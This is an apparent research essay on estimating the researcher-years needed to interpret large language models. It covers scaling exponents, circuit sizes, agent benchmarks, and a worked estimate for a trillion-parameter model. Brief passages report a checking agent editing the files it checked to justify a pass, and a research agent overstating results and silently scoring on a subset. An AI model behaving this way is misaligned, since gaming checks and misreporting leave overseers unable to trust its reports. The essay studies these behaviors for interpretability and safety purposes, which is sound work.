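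| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated sequences | over 20 | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts the whole family knew | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 or 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Facts each model knew | 135 | 36 | 4 | 1 or 8 | 1 | 1 |

The paper gives two values, 1 and 8, for factual recall in the smallest Qwen model. The smallest Pythia model couldn't continue repeated sequences at all, so its entry for that task doesn't describe a circuit.

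Venkatesh bases his case for architecture over size on the gap between the two families. Within the Pythia family, the counts show no steady trend. To test the procedure on them, we can fit an exponent to the two smaller Pythia models and predict the count for the third. For indirect objects, the prediction is 1 head and the true count is 3. For the facts that every model in the family could recall, the prediction is 24 and the true count is 93. For the separate set of facts that each model could recall, the prediction is too high, at 14 against a true count of 4. Two points are a poor basis for a fit, but each prediction is wrong by a factor of about three or four for a model only five times as large as the larger of the two fitted models.

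The 135 removals also cover nearly all of Pythia 160M's 144 heads. Removing them probably never isolated a localized circuit, so a line through that point compares two different situations.

The difference between the families has several possible causes. Pythia and Qwen had different training data, tokenizers and training recipes, and Venkatesh used a question-and-answer format for facts only with Qwen. Qwen models also use grouped-query attention, with six or seven query heads sharing one set of keys and values, so removing one shared key-value head can have the same effect as six or seven removals in Pythia. Multiplying Qwen's counts accordingly would erase its advantage on repeated sequences, where 6 removals in the 1.5-billion-parameter model become 36, against 22 in the Pythia model of similar size. It wouldn't erase the advantage on facts, where 1 removal becomes 6, against 50.

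In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both indirect objects and facts was in the first layer. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so removing that head may damage the model in general. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from the middle of the network, which did no harm, but this doesn't test whether removing part of the first layer also harms predictions on unrelated text. The result in the 1.5-billion-parameter model suggests more specific damage, because removing the head made the model prefer the wrong name, whereas general damage would more likely leave it with no preference. In the 7-billion-parameter model, though, removing the head left almost no preference.

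Even if the damage is specific, a circuit that breaks when it loses one head may still be hard to explain, because someone has to work out what the head reads, what it writes and how later layers use it. The count can also be high for a circuit that people understand fairly well. In GPT-2 small, backup heads compensated for the loss of the name-movers, although the researchers knew what the name-movers did. The count also omits MLPs, where earlier studies located much of factual recall.

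### Circuit size as a stand-in for hours

Circuit size seems closer to the amount a person has to read. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points during training. For each of four tasks (indirect objects, greater-than, gendered pronouns and subject-verb agreement), they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

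The models from 160 million parameters upward used much the same algorithm to identify indirect objects. Name-mover heads and copy-suppression heads together accounted for more than 70% of the effect at the last step in every model. The 160-million model was the only one without duplicate-token heads. Individual heads changed function during training. One name-mover in the 160-million model abruptly stopped copying names after about 30 billion tokens, and other heads compensated.

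Because the algorithm carries over, a researcher who has explained the small model's circuit mainly needs to find and test the heads that implement the algorithm in the larger model. The effort exponent for that behavior would therefore be low.

The circuits grew with the model. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both indirect objects and verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is, so these figures are consistent with a circuit that doubles or one that grows 50-fold. Tigges and colleagues also found that circuit size could fluctuate considerably during training while the algorithm stayed the same. They caution that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may behave differently, and that they studied only one family of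 models.

Searching for circuits adds noise to measurements of effort. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models. They varied only how common the words were and repeated each search three times on new examples. The circuits differed, and those for rarer words were larger, but they performed the same computation. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Counting edges from a single search would therefore show differences in effort that don't exist.

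The share of edges in the circuit fell from 30.9% to 2.8% as the models grew, with one exception at a billion parameters. But the 1.4-billion-parameter model has roughly 60 times as many possible edges as the 70-million-parameter model, so the circuit still grew about fivefold while parameters grew 20-fold. That implies that circuit size scales with parameter count with an exponent a little below 0.6. This estimate is fragile because Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a separate pruning threshold for each model and the smallest model was much worse at the task.

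Three other choices also change the measured size:

- **The unit.** Li and Subramani found that circuits made of features in Gemma 2 2B were about a tenth the size of circuits made of neurons, with 226 features against 2,242 neurons at one setting.
- **The search method.** In *Query Circuits* (2025), a new method explained single answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with circuits of 5,000 edges on average. A standard method couldn't reach the same modest faithfulness score with 300,000.
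- **The required score.** *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a standard model with one that had adversarial training, on indirect objects. The two needed the same number of edges to reach 85% of full performance, but the standard model was ahead at smaller circuit sizes.

If one team counted neurons in a small model and another counted features in a model 1,000 times as large, a tenfold difference between the two units would lower the fitted exponent by 1/3.

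### Explaining a behavior that small models lack

Some behaviors can't be tested this way because the smaller models don't have them. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind study, examines how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads per layer, answers multiple-choice questions with a letter. Chinchilla models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26% when they had to give the letter, no better than guessing among four options. The 70-billion model scored 68%. The researchers suspect that the ability appears only at larger scale because such questions are rare in the training text, not because the task is hard.

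Three existing methods worked on the larger model. Logit attribution calculates how much each component directly raises the score of the correct letter. It identified 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) that supplied 80% of the positive effect. The researchers then used activation patching to replace the outputs of all 45 with those from a question with a different answer. The model mostly switched to the other question's answer, so these components account for most of the model's choice of answer. Finally, the researchers sorted the heads into rough groups by their attention patterns. The most interesting group was the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output.

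Lieberum and colleagues could only partly explain those heads. They compressed the queries and keys to three dimensions each without hurting the heads' performance, and guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the heads should work equally well when the options have other labels. With random letters in place of A, B, C and D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the effect. The guess is therefore partly right, but the heads also use information specific to those four letters. With numbers as labels, the model did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

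The study mainly covers the end of the circuit. It offers preliminary evidence about the heads that gather the content of the right answer, but doesn't explain how the model identifies that answer. The 32 heads are not many more than the 26 in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, though Chinchilla has about 560 times as many parameters. A power law fitted to those two points would have an exponent of about 0.03, but it would compare the full circuit for one task with the last stage of the circuit for another.

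Lieberum and colleagues called the manual work very labor intensive and urged researchers to automate it, but they did not report how many hours it took. They credit János Kramár with extensively redesigning the team's software, which others had written for small models, to handle large ones. Later studies of Chinchilla could presumably reuse the software, so this work would not need to be repeated for each study.

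### Whether each unit takes the same effort

A fit to the number of neurons, features or heads assumes constant effort per unit. If that effort changes with size, the exponents add:

effort exponent = growth exponent of the number of units + growth exponent of the effort per unit

If effort per unit halves with each tenfold increase in parameters, a 1,000-fold increase divides the estimate by eight. If effort per unit doubles instead, the estimate is eight times as high.

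Chris Olah expects effort per unit to fall for a while and then rise. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post presented as an interpretation of his beliefs, describes how interpretability changes as models get stronger. Very simple models such as linear regression are easy to understand. Slightly stronger ones are harder because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused approximations. As models get stronger still, their concepts become crisper up to about human level. Olah's example is that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is more interpretable than the older AlexNet. Beyond human level, concepts stay crisp but become alien to people.

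On this curve, the effort exponent changes at least twice. A fit to the range where models get crisper would predict too little work for a model beyond the turning point, even if it accurately predicted the work for a held-out model below that point.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested models of intermediate size. They showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit of an image model and nine that barely activated it, then asked which of two new images would activate the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. More than 1,900 participants gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models, which ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Some of the models were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

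People scored around 80% on all nine models when the example images were real photographs, and larger models or datasets did not raise scores. Scores for the newest designs were slightly lower than for GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. Scores fell sharply when the new images activated the unit less extremely, so 80% is too high an estimate of how well people understood the units.

The comparison starts with GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, which Olah considered crisper than AlexNet. It doesn't include AlexNet, so his claim about that earlier improvement could still be right. Across the nine models, which span only a 13-fold range of parameters, Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign that units become easier to explain as models grow. They measured accuracy, but estimating an exponent for effort would require the time people took to reach a given accuracy.

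In a later study, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) examined neurons that recur in separately trained language models. They ran two models on the same 10 million tokens and matched each neuron with the one in the other model whose activity correlated most with its own. A pair counted only if each neuron was the other's best match. The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons.

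This is a full example of the fitting step, applied to neurons instead of hours. The number of shared neurons followed a power law in the total number of neurons almost exactly, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. The shared fraction therefore fell by a factor of about three to seven over the 50-fold range of neuron counts. Untrained networks had few shared neurons and showed no trend.

Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent with a model in which features compete for neurons. The feature ranked r has an importance proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1, and the network has a limited budget for giving features clean neurons of their own. Cleaning up a feature that is already clean helps less and less, so the best use of the budget is

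cleanness of feature r = (r₀ ÷ r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. If the budget is proportional to the number of neurons N, the cutoff grows as N^(1/β). Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of β between 2 and about 1.4.

The formula also predicts that features above the cutoff become cleaner as the model grows, and the measurements match this. In larger Pythia models, the shared neurons promoted a narrower set of words, while the rest stayed unselective. The shared neurons also became more specialized in code and math. One of them, in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, could on its own pick JavaScript out of a mixture of programming languages almost perfectly. Olah's prediction of crisper concepts therefore seems right for the shared neurons, which grow in number but make up a shrinking share of the network. If unselective neurons take more work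 to explain, an auditor who has to explain every neuron would find the average one harder to explain in a larger model.

Tests of random neurons show at most a small gain from model size. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an experiment much like EleutherAI's detection test, with GPT-4o mini describing 100 neurons per model. Making an ordinary model 32 times as wide raised accuracy from 0.565 to 0.667, where guessing gives 0.5. A model of the same width that keeps only its most active neurons on each input scored 0.866. How a developer trains a model can therefore affect effort per neuron more than the model's size does. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tests whether interpretability improves predictably with training compute in models with a built-in module for concepts. An exponent from such models may not apply to a frontier model without that module.

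None of these experiments reaches the last part of Olah's curve, where interpretability declines as concepts become alien. The 2019 post suggests that this decline depends on who is interpreting the model, and that interpretability might level off or keep rising if the human overseer had enough help from AI.

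## Separating human work from machine work

Language models already write most of the feature labels for large models. The simplest way to account for this help is to divide the estimate of human work by some factor. Suppose machines do 90% of the work on GPT-2 small, so people need 1 researcher-year instead of 10. If the scaling variable is 1,000 times larger for the large model and the exponent is 1, people then need 1,000 researcher-years for that model instead of 10,000.

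This assumes that the remaining human work grows with the same variable as the automated work. If machines label features while people check explanations of behaviors, the human work grows with the number of behaviors. If that number rises only 32-fold, the human work would take 32 researcher-years.

### Two terms with separate variables

An estimate that keeps the two kinds of work apart looks like this:

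total cost = hourly pay × human hours + machine cost per unit × number of units

The human hours cover only the tasks that machines can't do reliably, and they have their own scaling variable and exponent:

human hours = human hours on the small model × (human variable in the large model ÷ human variable in the small model)^(effort exponent)

One-time work, such as writing the labeling software, is a fixed cost on top.

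Suppose that machines label 1.5 million features in GPT-2 small and a billion in a model with 1,000 times as many parameters. At EleutherAI's prices, labeling with thorough checking costs about four cents a feature. People then check one machine-written explanation for each behavior. Each check takes 2.3 hours, the average Bai and colleagues measured for an AI agent's study of an open-ended question. The table assumes that GPT-2 small has 1,000 behaviors worth checking (an invented figure) and that a researcher-year costs $250,000.

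| | Machine labeling | Human checking | Human share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | $60,000 | 1.2 researcher-years, $290,000 | 83% |
| Large model, 32 times as many behaviors | $39 million | 37 researcher-years, $9.2 million | 19% |
| Large model, 1,000 times as many behaviors | $39 million | 1,150 researcher-years, $288 million | 88% |

The 1,000-fold row is based on the quantization model's assumption that skills grow in proportion to parameters, and the 32-fold row is based on skills growing as the square root of parameters. Halving the price of a label would cut the total cost by 40% in the 32-fold case but only 6% in the 1,000-fold case. The machine term excludes the larger cost of training the dictionary.

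People could also check a random sample. If they checked 1,000 explanations and found 10% wrong, the true error rate would probably be within two percentage points of that, however many explanations the model needed. The human term would stay at 1.2 researcher-years for a model of any size. But a sample wouldn't identify most of the wrong explanations, about 100,000 in a million, so it wouldn't be enough for an auditor who needs every explanation to be right.

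### What agents can do on their own

How much work people still have to do depends on how well AI agents (language models that run experiments and decide what to try next) can do the research. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 circuits from small networks that follow known programs, so the right answers were known. The agents were given the components of each circuit and had to propose a role for each component, then test it by intervening on the network.

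The best agent put 79% of the components in the right one of five categories, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common category. The top score for describing what a whole circuit does was 83%, but for written descriptions of single components it was only 0.59 out of 1. Most failures occurred during testing. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Code, working without the researchers' fixed procedure, intervened on the network in only 15 of 31 cases, and in four it never loaded the network.

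Khan and colleagues also tested agents on a natural circuit, ten components that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of them correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the best explanations of the small networks, got one right and seven wrong. Ten components is a small sample, but the result suggests that an agent's success rate on small circuits poorly predicts its success rate on a larger model.

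Finding the right feature in a large dictionary was also hard. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on searching the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B. In each of 20 tasks, an agent had to find the feature that best represented a given concept, such as Portuguese text or job postings. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, against 85.6 for reference features curated by experts. Agents came close to the experts at finding features that separate relevant texts from irrelevant ones (92.9 against 98.9), but did much worse at finding features that, when amplified, change what the model writes (31.5 against 57.8).

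Some agents designed good experiments but misread the results. Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then chose a feature that was more active on the English sentence than on the Portuguese one. But on another task, it rejected an apparent "cat" feature after noticing that the feature also responded to "catalytic converter". Agents built on generally stronger models tended to score higher, so these results may improve with newer models.

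Tests that ask agents to repeat published studies are less informative. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent that repeated six circuit analyses, using about 14 tool calls per component. It did no better than a model that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass. When the researchers mixed random noise into the experimental results for the indirect-object circuit, scores barely fell until noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, perhaps because the agent could still see the pattern or because it remembered the published answer. The published answers can also be wrong. An earlier study had labeled one head in Pythia 160M a previous-token head, but the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts.

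Redoing the agents' failures can take people far longer than checking the agents' work. Suppose agents explain 80% of behaviors correctly and people redo the rest by hand, taking five person-months for each, as inferred for the greater-than circuit. Averaged over all behaviors, this adds 167 hours each, about 70 times as long as the check. In the 32-fold case above, people would spend roughly 2,700 researcher-years redoing failures and 37 on checks. Redoing failures would take less time than checking only if the agents were wrong less than about 0.3% of the time.

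### Letting agents check the work

An AI agent can also do some of the checking. Bai and colleagues had one check the same 30 pieces of research that people had checked. A research agent had produced 20 of them, half repeating known results and half addressing open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories from published work by people. The checking agent ran the code and used a checklist to assess whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, whether the results could be reproduced, and whether they held for new models or inputs.

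The research agent's studies passed about 75% of the checks, and the human repositories passed 79%. Code quality checks failed 60% of the time, partly because of a test for redundant code on which people and the checking agent usually disagreed. None of the agent's 20 studies adequately addressed statistical uncertainty, while 60% of the human repositories did.

Some conclusions were wrong. In its indirect-object study, the agent claimed strong support for its hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, which means the circuit slightly favored the wrong name. In a study of acronyms, the agent calculated its main score on only the first 20 examples without saying so. The checking agent got a different result on the full dataset, and the human judges missed the problem.

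Three of the researchers worked through the same checklist by hand, and the checking agent agreed with them more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 failures they found, plus 51 others. It usually checked an agent's study in less than 30 minutes. When the checking agent couldn't run the code, agreement fell to about 45%.

The checking agent could reduce the hours per check, but the 20 failures it missed are a reason to keep people involved. In one, the research agent presented a figure as an average over a whole task when it came from only one part. In early runs, the checking agent also sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass. As long as a person has to review each behavior, faster checking reduces human hours by a constant factor, but those hours still scale with the number of behaviors.

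### One more year of engineering

A far lower estimate comes from a 2024 forum discussion of the sparse autoencoder paper by Gao and colleagues. A reader asked when researchers would have tools that could tell whether a model was scheming. One of the paper's authors replied that it would probably take a year or two to work out the main problems with autoencoders. For example, autoencoders might not efficiently capture some kinds of information, such as features arranged in a circle, and those trained on the residual stream weren't quite right for finding circuits. Scaling up a trusted recipe to capture all of a model's behavior might then add "another year of serial time". The author called all of these numbers very low confidence and basically made up.

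Serial time is calendar time, so the estimate doesn't include the number of people working. An assumed team of 30 would put in 30 researcher-years. The estimate is so low because it is based on the assumption that scaling up is engineering, which adds a fixed amount of work and a term for machine work, but almost no human work that grows with the model.

The same comment gives the main reason for doubt. The author expected the result to be an enormous sparse network in which "each node does some really boring tiny thing", and said the big research uncertainty was finding the important structures in it. The extra year would cover building the network but not understanding it. If a billion features had ten important connections each, reading them all at one second per connection would take about 1,400 researcher-years. Machines could read them faster, but someone would still have to know what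 a dangerous structure looks like when it consists of thousands of harmless-looking parts.

People may not have to read every node, though. In a deliberately simplified example, the author imagined opening up a model and finding that it was basically a giant lookup of similar cases. A few researchers could understand that principle and test it on samples, so the human term would hardly grow with model size. The author's hope depends on current models being simple or modular in some such way, and the author acknowledges that a future system might be too entangled to understand.

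The year or two allowed for a trusted recipe ended in mid-2026. Barez and colleagues still list dead, duplicated and unstable features among the problems with sparse autoencoders. Unstable features change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random starting point.

### Models trained to be easier to read

Developers could also shift some of the effort to training by building models that are easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe methods that make a model's features, weights or attention sparse from the start. In November 2025, OpenAI introduced the weight-sparse transformers whose pruned circuits took people about a day each.

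Setting weights to zero saves little computing, because graphics processors are built to multiply full matrices. A network that keeps one weight in 100 (an assumed share) takes about as much computing per training step as an ordinary network of the same shape, but it has only 1% as many trainable weights. To match an ordinary model's abilities, a developer would have to make the sparse network much larger and spend computing on all its zeros.

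Whether sparse training is worthwhile depends on the cost of the human work it replaces. In the 1,000-fold case above, human checking costs $288 million. If sparse training removed all of it, a developer whose training run normally costs $100 million would break even at 3.9 times that cost. A developer might accept a higher multiple to save time, since 1,150 researcher-years of skilled work may be harder to find than the money.

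The one-day figure is a poor baseline for ordinary models. Sparse weights are meant to keep neurons from mixing meanings, so the figure leaves out most of the work of untangling superposition. An ordinary model may also perform the same tasks by a different mechanism, so explaining the sparse circuit might not explain the ordinary one. If those tasks were as hard as greater-than, which took an inferred 100 working days in GPT-2 small, extrapolating from the one-day figure to an ordinary frontier model would start from a baseline 100 times too low.

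## Computing a range for a trillion-parameter model

A full calculation needs a model whose dimensions are public. Mistral AI published the weights of one such model, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026. The company lists 1.05 trillion parameters in total and 49 billion active on each token. The model has 72 layers, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

This calculation estimates the effort needed to explain a whole model, starting from an assumed baseline of 10 researcher-years for GPT-2 small. The baseline is assumed because nobody has finished such an explanation. The published studies of GPT-2 small's attention heads are compatible with anything from 5.5 to 53 researcher-years, and explaining the MLPs would add to that.

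Ten researcher-years would be enough to explain 24 behaviors at five person-months each, the pace inferred for the greater-than circuit, or 240,000 at five minutes each. So the baseline is reasonable only if GPT-2 small has very few behaviors or most of them are quick to explain.

### Where the trillion parameters are

Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends every token to 4 of 128 experts, and one more expert processes all tokens, as Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, describes. If all the experts are the same size, these figures show roughly where the parameters are. With E for the parameters in all the experts and R for the rest, in billions:

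E + R = 1,050

(5 ÷ 129) × E + R = 49

Subtracting one equation from the other gives E as about 1,041 and R as about 9, so the experts hold about 99% of the parameters. If every layer has its own 129 experts, the model has 9,288 experts with about 112 million parameters each, slightly fewer than GPT-2 small has in total.

Scaling by total parameters therefore comes close to treating each expert as another GPT-2 small that needs its own study of about nine researcher-years. But an expert is an MLP, with no attention heads, and most of the detailed work on GPT-2 small is about its heads.

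### One row for each variable

The table applies each scaling variable to the same two models, with the same baseline and an effort exponent of 1.

| Variable | GPT-2 small | Mistral Large 4 | Ratio | Researcher-years | Assumption that carries the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 124 million | 1.05 trillion | 8,500 | 85,000 | Every parameter takes the same effort, even in rarely used experts |
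| Active parameters | 124 million | 49 billion | 400 | 4,000 | Explaining the experts used on one token explains the others |
| Features | 80 million at most | 450 billion at most | 5,600 | 56,000 | Both models use the same share of their capacity |
| Behaviors | No count | No count | Cannot be filled | Cannot be filled | Someone can tell where one behavior ends and the next begins |
| Layers | 12 | 72 | 6 | 60 | A layer takes the same effort however wide it is |
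| Head pairs in different layers | 9,504 | 42 million | 4,400 | 44,000 | Each layer has 128 heads, and effort grows with the pairs |

The parameter rows need the fewest judgments, but they still require deciding whether to count the table of token vectors. Maier explains that 49 billion leaves out the embedding and output layers, which bring the active count to 52 billion. GPT-2 small's 124 million includes its table, so the matching figure is 52 billion and the ratio is 420. Leaving the table out of both models gives 49 billion against 85 million, a ratio of about 580, and raises the estimate from about 4,000 to 5,800 researcher-years. This increase is small compared with the differences between rows.

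The table's feature row uses the ceilings from the earlier counting argument, again at 16 bits per weight, and its ratio holds only if both models reach the same fraction of their ceilings. Under the other ways of counting features, the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 8,500, which would put the estimate anywhere from 10 to 85,000 researcher-years.

The behaviors row has a formula but no inputs:

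effort = 10 researcher-years × (behaviors in Mistral Large 4 ÷ behaviors in GPT-2 small)

The quantization model would give a ratio of 8,500. If the number of behaviors grew only as the square root of the parameter count, the ratio would be 92 and the estimate 920 researcher-years. The table includes neither figure because readers could mistake these guesses for counts.

Layers are easy to count in Mistral Large 4, but not in every recent model. Raschka lists GLM-5.4, which runs its middle 28 layers twice on each token. It has 78 distinct layers and 106 layer applications, so its layer ratio to GPT-2 small is 6.5 or 8.8. Someone explaining what each layer does would use the smaller count, but tracing a computation through the network might require the larger one, because a layer can do something different the second time.

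The head pairs come from this calculation:

pairs of layers × (heads per layer)² = (72 × 71 ÷ 2) × 128² = 2,556 × 16,384 ≈ 42 million

The estimate assumes 128 heads per layer, as in DeepSeek-V3, which also uses multi-head latent attention. With 64 heads per layer the ratio would be 1,100 instead of 4,400, and with 256 it would be about 17,600. Some layers in Mistral Large 4 also reuse keys and values, so some pairs of heads have fewer separate ways to compose than in GPT-2 small. The larger problem is that attention heads hold less than 1% of the model's parameters, compared with a third of the weights in the layers of GPT-2 small. An estimate based on pairs of heads assumes that the work on the experts grows at the same rate, and counting pairs provides no evidence for that.

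### Parts without a baseline

GPT-2 small has no counterpart to Mistral Large 4's router or to its sparse attention, which selects 2,048 earlier tokens for the heads to attend to. An auditor would have to explain how the model selects those tokens, because a head can't use a token that isn't selected.

The model also reads images through a vision encoder with 1.6 billion parameters. Scaling by parameters gives about 130 researcher-years for the encoder alone, more than twice what scaling by layers gives for the entire model. Neither figure is well supported, since a study of a text model provides little evidence about how long it takes to explain image processing.

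Training can also change the model without changing most of the table. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three weeks of extra training between the preview and the release raised the model's coding and cyber defense scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal, Mistral reports a rise of 13 percentage points, to 41%. Extra training of this kind changes the values of the weights but not their number, so the rows for parameters, layers and head pairs would be identical for both versions, as would the ceiling on features. Only a count of behaviors, or of the features the model really uses, could differ. An auditor who had explained the preview would need to find out how much of that explanation still held for the release.

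The choice of scaling variable also affects how much the estimate grows from one model to the next. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and 93 layers. Replacing Mistral Large 4 with Kimi K3 multiplies the estimate based on total parameters by 2.7, to about 226,000 researcher-years, but raises the estimate based on layers only from 60 to 78.

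### Varying the exponent

So far every row has used an exponent of 1. The next table keeps the 10 researcher-years and changes only the exponent.

| Variable | Ratio | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 8,500 | 920 | 85,000 | 7.8 million |
| Features | 5,600 | 750 | 56,000 | 4.2 million |
| Head pairs | 4,400 | 660 | 44,000 | 2.9 million |
| Active parameters | 400 | 200 | 4,000 | 80,000 |
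| Layers | 6 | 24 | 60 | 150 |

If total parameters are the scaling variable, a ratio of 8,500 gives an effort multiplier of about 92 at an exponent of 0.5 and about 780,000 at 1.5. A staff of 1,000 would need less than a year at an exponent of 0.5, 85 years at 1, and 7,800 years at 1.5.

Moving the exponent from 0.5 to 1.5 always multiplies the estimate by the ratio itself:

ratio^1.5 ÷ ratio^0.5 = ratio

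The exponent therefore matters most for the variables with the largest ratios. Scaling by layers gives a stable range, from 24 to 150 researcher-years, only because the ratio is 6. That stability is not evidence that layers are the right variable.

The same range of exponents also isn't equally plausible for every variable. If effort grows in proportion to total parameters, scaling by layers would require an exponent of about 5 to get the right answer for this model, which is far outside the table's range. The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted from Pythia models grew with parameter count, with an exponent slightly below 0.6. An exponent applies only to the variable it was measured against, so it would be a mistake to use this one for layers or head pairs.

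### Varying the baseline

Scaling a baseline of roughly 5 to 50 researcher-years by total parameters, with an exponent of 1, gives a range of 42,000 to 420,000 researcher-years.

The tenfold range in the baseline produces a tenfold range in the estimate, whichever variable and exponent someone chooses. Counting one-time work separately lowers the baseline within that range. If half of the 10 researcher-years went into inventing methods that also work on the larger model, the estimate is 5 + 5 × 8,500, or about 42,500 researcher-years.

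| Choice | Values tried | Highest estimate ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 0.5 to 1.5, with total parameters | 8,500 |
| Variable | Layers to total parameters, with exponent 1 | 1,400 |
| Baseline | 5 to 50 researcher-years | 10 |

Over the values tried here, the exponent changes the estimate most and the baseline changes it least. With total parameters as the scaling variable, varying the exponent over a range of about 0.25, such as 0.87 to 1.12, has the same effect as varying the baseline tenfold. A tenfold range in the baseline would matter more only if the exponent's range were narrower than that. Nobody has measured the exponent for researcher-hours that precisely. The fit to six Pythia models described earlier would have a standard error of about 0.22, and at this ratio of parameter counts one standard error multiplies or divides the estimate by about 7.

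The choice of scaling variable may matter less than the 1,400-fold spread in estimates suggests. Layers and active parameters are poor measures of a whole model, and without them the estimates in the remaining filled rows range from 44,000 to 85,000 researcher-years, within a factor of two. Measuring the baseline better would then help more than choosing among the three remaining variables.

That agreement is weak evidence, though. The ceiling on features comes from the parameter count, so those two rows were almost bound to agree. The head-pair estimate changes by a factor of four if the number of heads per layer is off by a factor of two. The behaviors row is still empty, and its value could fall well outside the other three.

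### From two extremes to a range

Multiplying the lowest baseline by the lowest multiplier, and the highest by the highest, gives the widest possible range for total parameters:

5 × 92 = 460 researcher-years

50 × 780,000 = 39 million researcher-years

Both ends require two extreme assumptions to be true at once. A more informative range says how likely the values inside it are. Taking logarithms to base 10 turns the multiplication into a sum:

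log(effort) = log(baseline) + exponent × log(8,500)

Raising the baseline from 5 to 50 adds 1 to the base-10 logarithm of the effort, while raising the exponent from 0.5 to 1.5 adds 3.93, the logarithm of 8,500. If all exponents in that range are equally likely, and all baselines are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the middle 80% of results runs from about 3,500 to 5.1 million researcher-years, with a median of about 134,000. The exponent then accounts for 94% of the variance in the logarithm of the effort.

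The equal likelihoods are invented, and giving an exponent of 1.5 less weight would lower the top of the range. The calculation also assumes that total parameters is the right scaling variable. Someone who thinks layers have a one-in-five chance of being the right variable should report the layers estimate next to this one, because averaging 60 with 85,000 gives a figure that matches neither estimate.

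### How to report the estimate

An estimate of this kind can be checked only if the person who publishes it states five things.

1. The unit of work. "Interpreting a model" could mean explaining one prompt, one behavior or the whole network, and the standard of completeness belongs here too.
2. The baseline and its coverage. This means the researcher-time spent on the small model, whether anyone measured it, and what share of the model it explained.
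3. The scaling variable, with the count for each model. For a mixture-of-experts model, the report has to say whether the count is total or active.
4. The exponent and its source. An exponent of 1 is usually a default that nobody tested. An exponent from circuit sizes measures the number of edges, which may not track hours.
5. A range, with the assumptions that produce each end.

An estimate that separates human from machine work needs the list once for each, because each kind of work has its own scaling variable. The target model's date or version is also worth stating, given how much three weeks of training changed Mistral Large 4.

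Consider an invented example that leaves nearly all of this out:

> Fully interpreting a trillion-parameter model would take 85,000 researcher-years.

The figure matches the first row of the table exactly, but a reader can't tell where it came from or what would change it. The same estimate, reported properly, might read:

We estimate the human effort needed, without help from automation, to explain how Mistral Large 4, as released on 29 October 2026, computes its output on every possible input. We assume that the same work on GPT-2 small would take 5 to 50 researcher-years. Nobody has done it, and our limits come from partial studies of the model's attention heads. We also assume that effort grows with total parameters (1.05 trillion against 124 million) raised to a power between 0.5 and 1.5. No one has measured this exponent for researcher-hours. If the exponent is uniformly distributed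 and the baseline log-uniformly distributed over these ranges, there is an 80% chance that the effort lies between 3,500 and 5.1 million researcher-years. With an exponent of exactly 1, the range would be 42,000 to 420,000 researcher-years if effort scales with parameters, or 30 to 300 if it scales with layers.

This range is too wide to plan a research program around, but a reader who disagrees with one of the assumptions can replace it. For example, changing the exponent to 1.2 and keeping everything else the same gives 260,000 to 2.6 million researcher-years.
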